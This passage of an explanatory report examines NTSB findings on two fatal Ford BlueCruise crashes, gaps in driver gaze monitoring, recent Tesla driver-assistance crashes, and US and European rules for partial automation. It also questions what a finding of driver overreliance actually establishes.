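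The San Antonio driver spent 80% of the last five seconds looking at the screen, in glances that each lasted less than two seconds. Drivers who look at the road only briefly between such glances can easily miss a rare hazard. In a laboratory experiment that the NTSB cites, people who saw brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

For the Philadelphia crash, investigators recreated the driver's position in a parked Mach-E. The system correctly recorded a look at the instruments when a test driver looked at the top of the empty steering wheel, but it recorded a look at the road when he held a phone there and looked at it. The camera faces the driver and cannot capture an object between the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators tested only one person, but the blind spot comes from the camera's position, so other drivers could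 probably exploit it too.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for cars sold in Europe, has stricter criteria in its October 2025 protocol:

| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before an alert | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected once they total 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated short looks |
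| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Must be detected |

The three-second limit would have alerted the San Antonio driver sooner during his long looks away, but the rule on repeated glances might not have helped. The count would have restarted if he looked at the road for two seconds after the second alert, and he then looked away for only about four to five more seconds before the crash.

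### Whether perfect gaze monitoring would be enough

A camera that tracked the driver's gaze perfectly would have detected the glances in San Antonio and the phone use in Philadelphia, but it might not have detected the alcohol impairment. Ford's camera system does not check for impairment or drowsiness, and the car's separate drowsiness detector works only while the driver is steering.

Perfect gaze data also would not show whether the driver expects the car to brake. The NTSB cites the Volvo track experiment, in which drivers hit obstacles they were looking at. Better monitoring should prevent some crashes like the one in San Antonio, but it can't ensure that a driver who sees the stopped car understands what is about to happen.

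The car can't always give drivers that understanding either. A display could warn them that cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when their car is travelling above 65 mph, but in Philadelphia the system recognised the Elantra too late to alert the driver to it.

The report favours systems designed to keep drivers involved, such as steering assistance that yields easily to the driver's hands and holds the lane less precisely. Drivers notice the imperfection and are less inclined to rely on the system. This approach is consistent with the idea that people recover better when they keep doing part of the task, but it works only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

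### The earlier Tesla investigations

NTSB had already investigated several crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, and in each it listed inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance among the probable causes. The evidence for inattention varied:

- **Williston, Florida, 2016.** The car hit an articulated lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.
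- **Mountain View, California, 2018.** The car hit a crash attenuator, a cushion that protects vehicles from the end of a barrier. The driver was playing a game on his phone.
- **Delray Beach, Florida, 2019.** The car hit another articulated lorry. Investigators inferred disengagement because the driver did not respond to an obvious hazard that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.

The Williston figure is less conclusive than it seems because a hand can rest on the wheel without turning it. The Delray Beach inference comes close to the circular reasoning discussed earlier. The gaze recordings from San Antonio are better evidence because they don't depend on the outcome.

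After the Williston crash, investigators urged six manufacturers to find a better measure of driver engagement than force on the steering wheel, and to block their systems on unsuitable roads. Ford wasn't one of the six, but by 2022 it had largely made both changes, using a camera to monitor drivers and limiting its hands-free mode to mapped motorways. The two Ford crashes show that drivers can defeat camera monitoring too, perhaps unintentionally in one case.

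### Tesla crashes reported in 2026

Two more recent crashes were unusual because the car using driver assistance was the stationary one. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Model 3s that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025. In Florida, a lorry pushed the car into a second lorry, and in Arizona a pickup truck hit the car from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to the US regulator confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged in each car.

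It is unclear from the reports why the cars stopped, because Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the car was within the system's permitted operating area, calling them confidential business information. The system might have malfunctioned, the driver might have braked, or the car might have stopped because the driver had become unresponsive. Some systems deliberately slow or stop the car when the driver doesn't respond. If a BlueCruise driver ignores every alert, the car slows to about 6 mph, or stops completely if the system can't detect the lane markings. This protects against a crash ahead but can create a stationary hazard for the traffic behind.

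Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) reported three further fatal crashes in the federal records, again with redactions. The records show that driver assistance was engaged, but not whether it failed, whether the driver was warned or whether there was time to respond. Without those details, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can classify the crashes as silent failures, announced failures or something else.

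### The driver who pressed the accelerator

A crash near Katy, Texas, shows that knowing only that automation was engaged can be misleading. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went through the front of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had been using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026), the preliminary federal report found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. This matched the local police's findings, according to McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026).

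Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026) reports that the NTSB's findings support Tesla's account that the driver caused the crash. Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator was also investigating.

This driver acted, but made the situation far worse. If the driver meant to brake and hit the wrong pedal, the failure was in carrying out the takeover rather than in noticing the need for one. If the driver meant to accelerate, the crash has little to do with takeover. Investigators can't tell which from a pedal recording. Either way, a fatal crash like this one falls under the US reporting rule for partial automation, which applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

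### What investigators recommended and what the rules require

In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) made six recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days:

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including ways to keep drivers engaged by design and maximum operating speeds |
| Road safety regulator (NHTSA) | Require cars to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes |
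| Road safety regulator (NHTSA) | Require cars to record the automation's status, alerts and faults |
| Road safety regulator (NHTSA) | Require monitoring that adds up short glances and recognises phones in the line of sight |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to its driver monitoring |
| Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and tighten the limits on speeding |

The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, and its two recommendations to Ford concern only new vehicles. The regulator had planned to consider rules on data recording for partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025. When the board published its findings in March 2026, the United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring.

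Europe has gone further. EU law has required new models to warn distracted drivers since 2024, and set July 2026 for extending the requirement to all new cars. Euro NCAP's criteria, which are stricter but not legally binding, require eye-tracking for the top rating.

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, and it requires these systems to monitor the driver's engagement. The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under the regulation in April 2026. Popa reports that, as of September, an EU-wide vote was due in October, and that the Dutch regulator withheld its safety review at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore can't check how the regulator judged whether drivers would stay engaged.

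In the United States, the nearest equivalent to Euro NCAP's tests is the partial automation rating that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced in March 2024. It covers how well the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat the monitoring. Manufacturers don't have to meet the criteria. IIHS has rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, so a good relative rating doesn't rule out the weaknesses that the two crashes exposed.

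### How often drivers recover

Investigators study the failures that ended in a crash, so their reports don't show how often drivers recover. The Chevrolet driver in San Antonio and the driver who swerved in Philadelphia both avoided the stopped cars, but they appear in the report only because somebody behind them did not. Two crashes among 1,000 BlueCruise drivers who came upon a stopped car at night would mean that 99.8% recovered, and two among ten would mean that 80% did, but the crash reports would look the same.

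Counting more crashes doesn't solve this problem, because manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the US total, while Ford submitted 35. Tesla's cars transmit data that alert the company to most of its reported crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

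The cars' recordings have gaps too. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the automation's data and the view ahead recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power as the reason, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived.

### What a finding of overreliance establishes

The NTSB could not interview either Ford driver. It inferred overreliance in San Antonio from the driver's brief looks at the road, the earlier alerts and signs that he understood BlueCruise. It inferred the same in Philadelphia from one earlier alert and from the driver probably holding her phone at the top of the wheel, which investigators took as an attempt to avoid alerts. She may have been trying to avoid them, but people also hold a phone there to keep the road in view.

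The report defines overreliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations it wasn't designed for. Because this definition describes behaviour, saying that the drivers' distraction "stemmed from" overreliance comes close to saying that they stopped monitoring because they weren't monitoring.

The San Antonio driver's behaviour fits at least three states of mind. He may have believed that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle, which would be a faulty mental model. He may have known that it might not, but thought a stopped vehicle very unlikely on a quiet motorway at night. Or he may have been absorbed in finding a charger and given the automation no thought. Drivers also look at navigation screens when driving by hand. Ford's detailed gaze recording runs only while BlueCruise is on, so investigators couldn't use it to compare his glances with and without the system.

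The report suggests that drivers update their mental models through use, learn that the system copes with a straight, quiet road, and then disengage from driving there. This explanation is plausible and resembles what happened on the Volvo track, but it attributes the problem to the automation's good record rather than to the driver's passive role. To establish what a particular driver believed, investigators would need evidence from before the crash, such as data from earlier trips that might show whether the driver usually braked for stopped traffic or waited for the car to do it.
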